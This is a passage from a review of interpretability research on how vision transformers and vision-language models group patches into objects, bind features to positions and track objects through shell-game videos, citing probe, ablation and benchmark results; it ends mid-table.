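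In another task, Li and colleagues asked four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash usually wrote out its whole search again, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 sometimes referred to its earlier analysis. Repeating a search shows that the model didn't rely on a stored answer, but a solver with a good map might also search again to check the route. All four models date from 2025, and three are the smaller versions in their families, so their accuracies don't set a limit for newer systems.

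*SpatialText* (2026) tests language models on descriptions of real rooms. The models could retrieve stated relations and reason in a fixed frame such as north and south, but they failed systematically when a question required them to take the viewpoint of someone in the room. Some errors followed common associations instead of the description, such as placing the bed in the north. A model with a set of coordinates could change viewpoint by rotating them, so these models either lack usable coordinates or can't carry out the rotation.

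### Places that no sentence mentions

If a text says that a lamp stands in one corner of a room and a chair in the opposite corner, a dense map would also have an entry for the floor between them. The binding experiments show no sign of such an entry. Binding and ordering IDs are attached to words in the text, and no word in this text refers to the floor. The directions for "above" and "left" relate named objects to each other. A model can still answer a question about the middle of the room, but it could work out the answer from the two objects when asked.

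Training can produce a more continuous record of space. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned language models on geographic tasks, using several ways of encoding a location. The models' activations for locations across Los Angeles formed smooth regions on the map when the encoding was a continuous vector, and more broken-up regions when it was text. But the prompt supplied each location, so the model never had to represent a place that wasn't in the prompt. The geography was also stored in the weights, whereas a newly described room can be represented only in the activations.

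Othello-GPT learned to represent empty squares from lists of moves, so a model can learn a map from text. But every game it was trained on used the same board, while a general language model reads about a different room each time, usually without enough detail to divide the room into cells. These models most likely store entries for the things a text mentions, sometimes with rough spatial relations, and compute the rest when a question requires it. To show that they store a dense map instead, an experiment would have to find where the activations represent a place the text doesn't mention, edit them to add an obstacle there, and change the model's route as a result.

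## Vision transformers and the grouping of patches into objects

A vision transformer starts with a map, because it keeps one activation vector for each patch of the picture. But a grid of patches doesn't record that a deer's head and its hind legs belong to the same animal. A network could add this information by marking the patches of each object, much as language models mark the two members of a pair with a binding ID.

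Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether trained networks group patches into objects. They mainly studied DINOv2, which is trained on unlabelled pictures to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. They trained probes to predict, from the activations x and y of two patches, whether both lie on the same object. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects.

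A linear probe can only add up evidence from each patch separately. Suppose the patches of one object carry the tag +1 and those of another carry −1. The product of two tags is 1 for the same object and −1 for different objects, but a linear probe can't multiply, which is also why it couldn't read the colours of Othello discs. A quadratic probe can:

P(same) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability and W is a symmetric matrix of learned weights.

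The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one, reaching 90.2% accuracy about three quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" gets 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects, so the probe made about 64% fewer mistakes than that rule. The probe reached 84.2% on a network trained to name the main object in a picture, 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches.

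### Comparing pairs or numbering objects

Li and colleagues also tried a probe that first assigns each patch to a numbered object and then checks whether the numbers match. If the probe gives one patch a 90% chance of belonging to object 1 and the other an 80% chance, with the remaining probability on object 2, the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the network stores an object number in each patch, this probe should work about as well as comparing the patches directly, but it worked less well. A probe that compared the patches' object classes also did worse than the direct comparison, so the direct comparison uses more than the fact that both patches show a deer.

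A network that can compute whether any two patches belong to the same object doesn't need a list of objects. It doesn't have to count the objects or number them. Attention multiplies two patches' activations through learned weights, so the next layer could use this pairwise information directly.

The result doesn't rule out tags, however. The quadratic probe in effect extracts a short vector from each of two patches and checks whether the vectors match. Li and colleagues compare these vectors to the binding IDs in language models. If the tag were a continuous quantity, such as the rough position of the object's centre, comparing tags directly would work, but assigning each tag one of a fixed set of numbers would lose detail. The numbering is also arbitrary. The deer may be object 1 in one picture and object 2 in the next, which makes it harder to train the numbering probe to find a consistent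 rule.

### Two identical cars

Any such tag must depend partly on position. Li and colleagues prove that attention gives two identical patches identical outputs unless the network also receives their positions. They then tested DINOv2 on a picture of two identical red cars, a third car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe distinguished the identical cars. Towards the last layers, it increasingly treated them as one object, and the positions of patches became harder to decode. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and then discards it.

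To test whether the grouping signal matters, researchers extracted the part of each activation that the probe uses and shuffled these parts among the patches of a picture. They then retrained a simple read-out to outline objects. Its intersection-over-union score for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the score rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also raised the error on DINOv2's own training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

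The information that Li and colleagues shuffled was evidently useful, but it may not have been only about grouping. The probe's weights mix many dimensions of the activation, which could also carry texture or position. Shuffling a random part of the activation of the same size would help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

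### Grouping weakens with distance

An average accuracy of 90% could hide a signal that works only for nearby patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, used the same kind of probe to measure how the probability of "same object" depends on the distance d between two patches that really do share an object. The results fit the curve

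P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c.

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43 on COCO, another collection of outlined photographs. The part that depends on distance therefore halves about every 3.8 patches. The observed probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

Object size hardly changed the curve. On ADE20K, pairs of patches less than three patches apart had a probability of 0.74 whether the object covered 8 patches or more than 64. But larger objects contain more pairs of distant patches, which helps explain why accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for the largest.

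If all the patches of an object led to one pointer, the curve would be flat. The decline is evidence against a plain pointer system, but Singal warns that any smooth features should show some decline, because nearby patches tend to have similar activations. Singal gives more weight to the floor, c, which nearness can't explain.

The floor of 0.43 may not come from pointers either. The probe separated patches on different objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than patches from different classes. With a simple measure of similarity between activations, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. Singal concludes that the part of the signal that survives at long distances tracks the class rather than the individual object. In that case, the network links the two ends of a train partly because both look like parts of a train, and it may link them to the next train as well. The curve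 was also fitted only to same-object pairs, so it can't show whether distant patches of different objects score well below 0.43, which would make the floor stronger evidence of grouping.

The probe's training may have exaggerated the decline. Singal balanced the training pairs between same and different objects, but apparently not by distance. Patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can learn to answer "different" whenever two patches are far apart, provided that it can read their positions. Singal found a decline with three types of probe, but all three could have learned this shortcut. It is a strong one. On pairs of objects from the same category in COCO, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.79 for nearness alone. (AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5.)

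Other results are hard to explain by nearness. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues' probe separated overlapping deer and joined disconnected regions of the same deer. This is one picture rather than a measurement, but it would be expected from pointers, and a chain of neighbouring patches could not produce it. Singal found that occlusion made almost no difference to how well objects held together when objects of equal size were compared. Before this correction, partly hidden objects seemed to hold together better because they tended to be larger.

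### Distance in human vision

People group the parts of an object more slowly when the parts are further apart. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. One dot was in the centre, where the students had to keep their eyes, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees away. The students took longer at the greater distance when the dots were on the same object, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

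The distance test therefore doesn't cleanly separate networks from people. Pylyshyn's indexes are supposed to give direct access to an object, but the visual system first has to work out what belongs to the object, and that may take longer at greater distances. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) models this process as attention that spreads through an object, guided by the similarity of its patches. Still, distance slowed the students, who answered correctly 90% of the time, whereas it made Singal's probe less likely to link the patches at all.

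Vision transformers may also build objects from neighbouring patches. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs a few pixels apart. It reached 98.7% on DINOv2, but at most 87.2% when they broke up the outlines by rotating or rearranging the patches. Some of this drop may come from testing the probe on unfamiliar pictures. But they also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an outline continues from one patch into the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often hurt the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori call these ablation results "somewhat preliminary", since many networks have more than five such heads.

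### Patches that look to the same place

*Objects as Addresses* compares pairs of patches on the same object with pairs that span two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. It matches the pairs for distance and direction, which removes nearness as a clue. For example, if two patches on a single zebra are three rows and one column apart, they are matched with a pair that has the same offset but spans two zebras. The study measures how well the networks' own comparisons separate the two kinds of pairs, without training a probe.

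Across eight networks, the similarity of two patches' activations predicted whether they belonged to the same object with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63. The best comparisons of queries, keys or attention weights inside attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81. Attention values were better at distinguishing categories. At these heads, the networks seem to distinguish individual objects more by where their patches get information from than by what the patches contain.

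The study summarises where a patch looks by its "attention address",

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j,

where p_j is the row and column of patch j and A_ij is the attention that patch i pays to it. A patch that divides its attention equally between row 4, column 6 and row 6, column 8 has the address row 5, column 7. Patches of one object tend to have similar addresses. In one DINOv2 head, these two coordinates were enough to tell whether two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person, with an AUC of 0.935. The similarity of the activations themselves scored 0.651.

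Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it while the other's barely changed. This happened in layer 10 of 12, although Li and colleagues found that the representations of identical cars merge in the late layers. The two results are compatible if the activations become more alike but certain attention heads can still extract the difference.

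The addresses come partly from the queries. Each key contains a fairly regular code for its patch's position, and five numbers computed from a query determine which region of this code the query matches best. Replacing these five numbers in the query of a patch on person A with those from a patch on person B moved the head's attention towards B, and the predicted shift accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual shift. An equally large random change to the query that kept the five numbers the same had little effect. But later heads still favoured person A, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the network as a whole assigned the patch to.

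Like an object pointer, an address picks out an individual without describing it. But the network has no single entry for the zebra. It computes a separate address for each of the zebra's patches, and the edit changed only one of them. Moving a whole object would presumably require changing many patches, as it would on a map with an object label in every cell.

### Eighteen objects at once

A dense map should not run out of entries after four or five objects. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2-Large on pictures with 18 coloured shapes. A probe had to determine which of the 64 combinations of 8 colours and 8 shapes each picture contained.

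They measured the answer in bits. If O is the list of combinations present and Z is the network's representation, the information about O in Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty before looking at Z and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. The test pictures had 39.9 bits of uncertainty. A probe that could attend to all the patches recovered 36.8 bits, or 92%. The best probe on the network's summary token, a single vector for the whole picture, recovered 19.4 bits, or 49%.

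The patches therefore hold information about far more objects than a set of four or five pointers could. Each shape's colour and outline are in roughly the same place, so a map can keep them together by storing both there. The summary token has no such layout and loses about half the information. Huang and colleagues note that the network may not use all of this information.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in computer-generated scenes so that objects hid more of each other. The share of binding information that a probe could recover, beyond what the features alone explained, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. This doesn't contradict Singal's result on occlusion, because Huang and colleagues averaged the patches together before probing and tested which features belong together, not which patches do.

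### DINO, CLIP and MAE

Li and colleagues inferred from MAE's low score that networks learn to group patches only under certain training objectives. Singal's result for MAE was even lower, with an AUC of 0.54, against 0.85 for CLIP. CLIP's curve resembled DINOv3's, with a λ of about 7.6 patches and a floor of 0.42, while MAE had too weak a signal to fit one. Other tests rank the networks differently:

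| Network | Li and colleagues: any two patches | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs | Adeli and colleagues: two dots | *Objects as Addresses*: same category (AUC of attention, COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 0.738 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | not tested | 0.746 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 80.7% | 0.765 |
| Trained on labels | 84.2% | 95.5% | 71–72% | 0.625 |
| No information | 72.6% | 50.1% | 50% | 0.5 |

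MAE has the highest score in two of the four tests. Both involve objects that look alike or belong to the same category, so recognising an object's category helps little. Filling in a hidden patch requires working out which nearby outlines continue into it, so MAE may learn to separate individual objects without learning much about categories. In ordinary photographs, most neighbouring objects belong to different categories, so a network that recognises categories has an advantage.

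The tests also examined different parts of the networks. Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, while the label-trained network in Li and colleagues' study scored best at a layer less than halfway through. *Objects as Addresses* looked inside attention heads, where MAE's signal was much stronger than in its activations. MAE's low scores therefore show that its grouping is hard to read with one kind of probe on ordinary photographs, not that it has none.

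### From objects to relations

Once a network has grouped the patches, it can compare objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two small objects had the same colour and shape. CLIP and DINOv2 were right at least 97% of the time. In CLIP, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object in the first six of 12 layers, and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call the processing within objects the perceptual stage and the comparison between them the relational stage.

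They tested the perceptual stage by copying an object's colour from one picture's activations into another's. In early layers, this changed the represented colour but not the shape, and the network's answer changed to match. From layer 5 onwards the edits stopped working, presumably because the network had already passed on the colour information.

A harder task tested the relational stage with pictures of two pairs of objects. The network had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation, meaning that both matched or both were mismatched. At layer 5, adding one direction to the activations of a matching pair made CLIP treat it as mismatched, whatever its colours and shapes. CLIP evidently represented the relation separately from the objects.

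Not all networks developed the two stages. The original DINO did not develop them on the harder task, and a network without pretraining scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. Lepori and colleagues then added two training objectives, one that separated colour from shape and one that encouraged attention within objects first and between them later. The score rose to 94.1% with both objectives, but neither helped much alone.

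Their objects were too small to distinguish attention within an object from attention to nearby patches. In the main CLIP network, each object filled a block of four patches, all immediate neighbours. Tartaglini and Lepori later found heads in the early layers that follow outlines from patch to patch, which supports the idea of a perceptual stage. But *Objects as Addresses* found that in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, the heads that best separate individual objects are in the last layers, so these networks don't finish separating objects before the relational stage would begin. These networks weren't fine-tuned on a comparison task, which may explain some of the difference.

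After layer 6 of the fine-tuned CLIP network, nearly all the attention from object patches went to background patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network had moved its processing into these patches and was using them as working memory. This kind of storage could make the empty-space test falsely indicate a map.

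## How vision-language models pick out one object among several

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that receives a picture as patch tokens, encoded by a vision network, along with the words of a prompt. To answer a question about part of the picture, it has to identify which object the question is about, and grouping patches into objects isn't enough for that. If the prompt asks for the colour of the triangle, the model has to match the word "triangle" to some of the patches and take the colour from those patches only.

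In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced these steps in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes, with each shape covering four patches, and a caption that left one shape out. For a picture of an orange triangle and a purple one, the caption might be "This is an image with an orange triangle and a", and the model had to continue with "purple triangle".

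At the caption's last word, the activations in layers 19 and 20 clustered by the missing object's position, regardless of its colour or shape. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by colour and shape instead. The model apparently computes the missing object's position before it retrieves its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the vector that represents the position a position ID.

In a later version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*) extended the analysis to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families and found the same sequence in all of them. The two versions locate the steps in slightly different layers of Qwen2-VL:

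| Step | Where in the caption | Layers, 2025 version | Layers, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the places of the objects already named | At the words for each object | 15–17 | 12–16 |
| Compute the place of the missing object | At the last word | 18–21 | 18–19 |
| Fetch its colour and shape | At the last word | 21–27 | 20–27 |

### Testing single attention heads

Clusters don't show that the model uses the place to find the features. To test this, Assouel and colleagues ran the model on pictures of two objects and replaced the output of one attention head at the last word with its output from a different picture. They gave each head a causal mediation score:

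s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a]).

Here M(c)[a] is the model's raw score for the word a in the original run c, and c\* is the run with the replacement. The correct answer is a, and a\* is the answer the replacement should produce if the head does the job being tested. If a scores 5 points above a\* in the original run and 1 point below it after the replacement, the head scores 6.

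Copying from two different pictures separates heads that carry a place from heads that carry features. The caption always mentions only the orange triangle:

| | Original picture | Triangles swapped | New triangle on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Orange | Purple | Orange |
| Right | Purple | Orange | Pink |
| Answer if the copied head carries a place | | Orange | Purple |
| Answer if the copied head carries features | | Purple | Pink |

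In the swapped picture, the missing triangle is on the left. A head that carries the triangle's position therefore brings "left" into the original run, where the left triangle is orange, while a head that carries its colour brings "purple", which was already the answer. Heads in layers 18 to 21 changed the answer to "orange" when taken from the swapped picture, and heads in layers 21 to 27 changed it to "pink" when taken from the picture with the new triangle.

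The heads' attention fits these roles. The heads that compute the place attended mostly to the caption's words for the previous object, presumably to avoid naming it again. The heads that fetch features attended to the patches of the missing object. Llama-3-70B's lookbacks work similarly, in that the model retrieves an ordering ID and then uses it to find a word.

### Swapping the keys of two objects

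If the model looks up features by place, each object's patches must carry a matching position ID in their keys. Assouel and colleagues tested this with pictures of four shapes in a 2 by 2 grid and a prompt that asked for the colour of one of them. They estimated the difference between the IDs of two places, A and B, from the patches' keys:

D(A→B) = E[k_B − k_A],

where k_A and k_B are the average keys of the four patches at each place, and E is the average over many pictures. As with binding vectors in language models, the objects' own features should largely cancel out in the average. The researchers then exchanged the two IDs:

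K_A' = K_A + D(A→B) and K_B' = K_B − D(A→B).

Making this change in layers 21 to 28 led the model to report the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The change worked far less well before layer 21, where few heads fetch features, and when applied to every layer at once, perhaps because that disturbed earlier steps.

For the single-entry edit, this result suggests a mix of dense map and pointers. The features stay in the patches, which still form a map, and the position ID works as an address in that map. But on the image side, each object's ID is stored in all four of its patches rather than in a single entry. The researchers had to edit every copy, as they would on a map with an object label in each cell.

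At the last word of the prompt, one vector determines which object the model describes. Assouel and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals in realistic settings such as beaches and museums. At that word, they subtracted the ID for one side and added the ID for the other. This made all seven models name the wrong animal's colour more than 79% of the time, and editing the heads for the other two steps worked about as reliably. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination.

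### Places relative to other objects

A position ID could represent an object's location in the picture, such as "the centre", or its place among the objects, such as "the lower right one". To find out which, Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a 2 by 2 block and moved the block around a 3 by 3 grid so that one object was always in the centre. The object in the centre was at the lower right of the block in one picture and at the upper left in another. In the Qwen models, the ID matched the object's place in the block. The LLaVA models showed a weaker preference.

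A dense map would give the centre the same code in every picture. A code that changes with the arrangement of the objects fits a list better, and it has no obvious way to represent an empty spot. This applies only to the vector the model uses to choose an object. The patches could still hold a map with a fixed code for each location.

The IDs also seem to have an order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a regular grid, it always named them in reading order, starting at the upper left. In every test, swapping the first object's ID with another's changed which object the model named first. When the objects were arranged irregularly, the model tended to follow this order but didn't always.

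### Errors when objects share features

To locate "the red square", the model has to match that description to patches of the picture. This is harder when the picture also contains a red circle and a blue square. Assouel and colleagues compared pictures in which the objects' features were as distinct as possible with pictures that used every combination of a few colours and shapes. With nine objects, for example, the first kind had nine colours and nine shapes, and the second had three of each.

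The position IDs were weaker when objects shared features, both at the words for the named objects and at the last word. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers replaced the activation at the last word with a cleaner one. They took its average over pictures with distinct features in which the missing object had stood in the same place. The 2026 version made a similar replacement in the outputs of the heads that compute the missing object's place, and tested four other models:

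| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared, with cleaner IDs | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

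Cleaner IDs recovered about half the loss in Qwen2-VL, but much less in most of the other models. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained little because its IDs were imprecise even in the pictures with distinct features.

The replacement can also correct a wrong location, not just sharpen a blurred ID, because the researchers picked the average that matched the missing object's true location. The gain therefore shows that many errors arise by the time the model has chosen a location, but not what goes wrong before that. The 2025 version says that the source of the interference is still unclear.

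Qwen2-VL's accuracy also fell from 99% with nine distinct objects to 79% with sixteen. The pictures grew with the grid, which kept the spacing between objects constant, as a test of object count requires. But the sixteen objects had only nine colours and nine shapes, so some shared a colour or shape even in the "distinct" pictures. The caption was also longer, naming fifteen objects instead of eight.

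The model's 99% accuracy with nine objects would be hard to explain if it used a fixed set of four or five pointers. It has no obvious need for such a set, since it stores each named object's position at the words that name it in the caption, and a longer caption has room for more position IDs.

### Counting and searching one object at a time

The same kind of interference may explain why VLMs are bad at counting and at finding a target among similar objects. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) linked these failures to binding and found that the models had trouble under the same conditions as people. People make such errors mostly when they have to judge a scene at a glance, without time to attend to one object after another.

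In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's activations for a green T resembled those for a green L and a red T. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if the model combined separate codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if it used a separate code for every combination. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to objects that shared one feature with the target.

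Researchers trained one copy of a vision-language model to answer counting questions directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both copies learned to count up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the direct copy's accuracy dropped to 0%, while the copy that pointed to each object still did well. Both copies struggled to count objects in photographs, even with familiar numbers.

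The drop to 0% is weaker evidence of a limit on the number of objects than it seems. The direct copy never had to answer "11" in training, so it may have learned not to. The other copy numbered its coordinates as it wrote them, so it could read the total from the last label.

Visual search is a better comparison, because the answer is just "true" or "false". Both copies were nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects, the task they were trained on. Only the copy that pointed to each object could also handle pictures with several targets, even though extra targets should make the search easier.

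Pointing in text also changes a model's attention. Molmo-7B, which its developers trained to write coordinates, attends to one object at a time as it writes them, most clearly in layer 19. Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention for one object with the attention for an object further down the list. Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the ones in between. When they substituted the attention for an earlier object, Molmo went back to where it had been interrupted rather than starting again from the earlier object. It must therefore have some record of what it has already listed, possibly the coordinates in its own text.

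All of these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that VLMs still perform noticeably worse when scenes are cluttered or objects share features, but the studies they cite are from 2023 to 2025. Videos of moving objects provide better evidence on the leading models of 2026.

### Position IDs and visual indexes

A position ID meets one of the main requirements of Pylyshyn's theory of visual indexes, because it contains none of the object's features.

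But a position ID is little more than a location, while Pylyshyn's theory says that an index is not a location. Qwen2-VL also starts from a description, such as "orange triangle", and searches for patches that match it, whereas in the theory people can't use a description to choose which object to index. And there is no sign that position IDs run out after four or five objects, as indexes do in the theory.

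An index is also supposed to stay with its object when the object moves, which still pictures can't test. I suspect a position ID wouldn't. If two objects traded places, they would probably trade IDs too, and the one now on the left would get the ID for "left".

### The shell game

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and moves the cups around, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, turned this into a test called VET-Bench, with 50 videos of cups and 50 of playing cards. Each video shows three objects that look the same and trade places five times in about 12 seconds. From one frame to the next, no object moves more than half the smallest distance between objects, so a viewer can always tell which is which by following their paths.

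Models could score well on older tests without tracking objects. The Perception Test, a collection of real recordings, includes cup games in which some cups are transparent or look different from the others. Gemini-3-Pro answered 80% of the cup-game questions correctly. On the 65 videos in which three identical, opaque cups changed places, it got 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

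Every existing model that Liu and Lee tested on VET-Bench scored close to 33%, including models that reason in writing before they answer. Most could locate the ball if the cups never moved, but a single swap greatly reduced their accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro often wrote a sensible list of swaps that didn't match the video. Liu and Lee then trained Molmo2, a video model that can output an object's coordinates, to write those coordinates for every half second of the video before answering. After training on 300 text examples and no video, it scored 91%.

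Later in 2026, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested newer models. They added games with 16 swaps, and also shell games from another benchmark, MET-Bench, which shows one image per swap instead of continuous motion:

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
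| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 26% | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84% | 92% | 99% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32% | 38% | 36% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96% | 100% | 98% | 34% | 40% |
| Molmo2, with written coordinates | 92% | 90% | 34% | 70% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100% | 100% | 92% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 91% | 99% |

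Leading models can now solve short shell games, but only if they reason in writing first. GPT-6 Sol writes about 600 tokens per VET-Bench video, and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly 1,000. This text records where the ball is, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the activations contain a pointer to it. Another system, which calls SAM 2 to follow the cups, solved all the games with 5 swaps and 83% of those with 16, even though SAM 2 can confuse objects that look alike.

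### Why direct answers fail

A model has to apply each swap to the result of the previous one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these steps it can carry out before it answers. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects through videos of any length is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. Transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than NC¹.

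The proof doesn't cover games as short as three cups and five swaps. Liu and Lee also failed to teach a small model these games when they trained it only on final answers, but Ye and colleagues succeeded with Qwen3.5-4B, which they also trained to name the ball's position after every quarter of a second of video. The failure on short games therefore seems to come from the training, while the failure on long ones looks more like a limit of the architecture.

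Linear probes support this explanation. After one or two swaps, Ye and colleagues could read the ball's position from an early layer of the trained Qwen3.5-4B. They had to look one attention layer deeper for about every two further swaps, and after about ten swaps they could no longer read the position from any layer.

Their own model, RecurrentVLM, avoids the problem by changing what the attention layers remember. A standard layer computes the keys and values of past frames from its input. RecurrentVLM computes them from the layer's output z:

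k = W_K z and v = W_V z.

The layer can therefore look up the ball's last position, combine it with the current swap, and store the new position for the next step. In games of 100 swaps, probes could decode the ball's position after the fourth attention layer throughout the game, with an average accuracy of about 95%. However, after training on the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM was 7.7 points worse than the standard model at questions about the order of events, apparently because it overwrites earlier details.

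Ye and colleagues also copied this memory from one game into another halfway through. The model's later answers matched the game the memory came from in 98% of cases, and in 83% when the researchers copied only the memory of the latest frames. A pointer that the model updates after every swap would produce this result, but so would a map of three places with the ball marked on one of them. The same ambiguity arose with the taxi in the Manhattan network.

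Games with several balls demand more. RecurrentVLM, trained on up to 30 swaps, was right at least 87% of the time after 50 swaps with up to three balls under three or five cups. When there are three balls under three cups, every cup hides one, so the model has to keep track of which ball is which. People following several targets soon forget which is which. RecurrentVLM had help learning to do this, though, because during training it was given the position of every ball after each swap.

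## Where vision-language models hold the layout of a picture

By the time it reads the last word of a question, a vision-language model has computed the position ID of the object it will describe. It must get this position from some record of the picture's layout. In 2026, three research groups found that record in three different parts of the model.

A small network called the projector converts each patch's vector from the vision encoder into a token for the language model. The model could store the layout in the patches that show objects, in the background patches around them, or in the words that name the objects.

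### Swapping squares and swapping strips

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found information about a picture's layout in the background as well as the objects. They gave five models pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They also trained linear probes to tell the left, middle and right squares apart, using the squares' patches taken just after the projector.

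The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. On bare background, they also labelled patches above or below the left square as "left", so they divided the picture into vertical strips. Squares in a column produced horizontal strips, and squares on a diagonal produced diagonal ones.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers copied patches from a second picture with the colours in reverse order. They put the red square from the right of the second picture in place of the red square on the left of the first, and did the same for blue:

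| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second picture | Blue | Green | Red |
| First picture after the swap | Red, with the code for "right" | Green | Blue, with the code for "left" |

The colours stay where they were, but a model that relies on the codes should now give blue as the colour of the square to the left of the green one. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' patches did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the squares together with their background strips changed it reliably, at the language model's input and in its layers up to about the 24th. Cui, Prakash and colleagues got similar results with photographs as backgrounds.

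But the two swaps differ greatly in size. Qwen2-VL receives these pictures as a 12 by 12 grid of tokens. The two full-height strips, each four columns wide, contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain eight. The larger swap may work partly because it leaves so little of the original picture. The researchers did not report swapping only the background, which would have shown whether that is enough to change the answer.

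They also tested what happens without position information from the vision encoder. They replaced each square's patches with patches from a picture with a single square of the same colour in the middle, and took the background from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Swapping only the squares' patches now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20. The language model had apparently built its own position code on the object patches, as a backup for the one it normally gets from the vision encoder.

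Pixtral-12B seems to depend on this second code all the time. Strip swaps changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the second code worked after the researchers removed the vision encoder's code. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, perhaps because the second code is weaker. Removing the vision encoder's code raised the model's accuracy on coloured shapes from 55% to 78%, so the vision encoder is not the main source of the layout in every model.

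### Adding the same directions to every patch

Cui, Prakash and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes on ordinary photographs from COCO, where it had to say whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. They steered the model by adding the probes' directions to every patch, scaled by a chosen strength α. An example counted as correct only if the model answered correctly with the two options in both orders.

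| Edit | Qwen2-VL-2B: accuracy | Qwen2-VL-2B: failures corrected | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy | Gemma-3-4B: failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | | 53% | |
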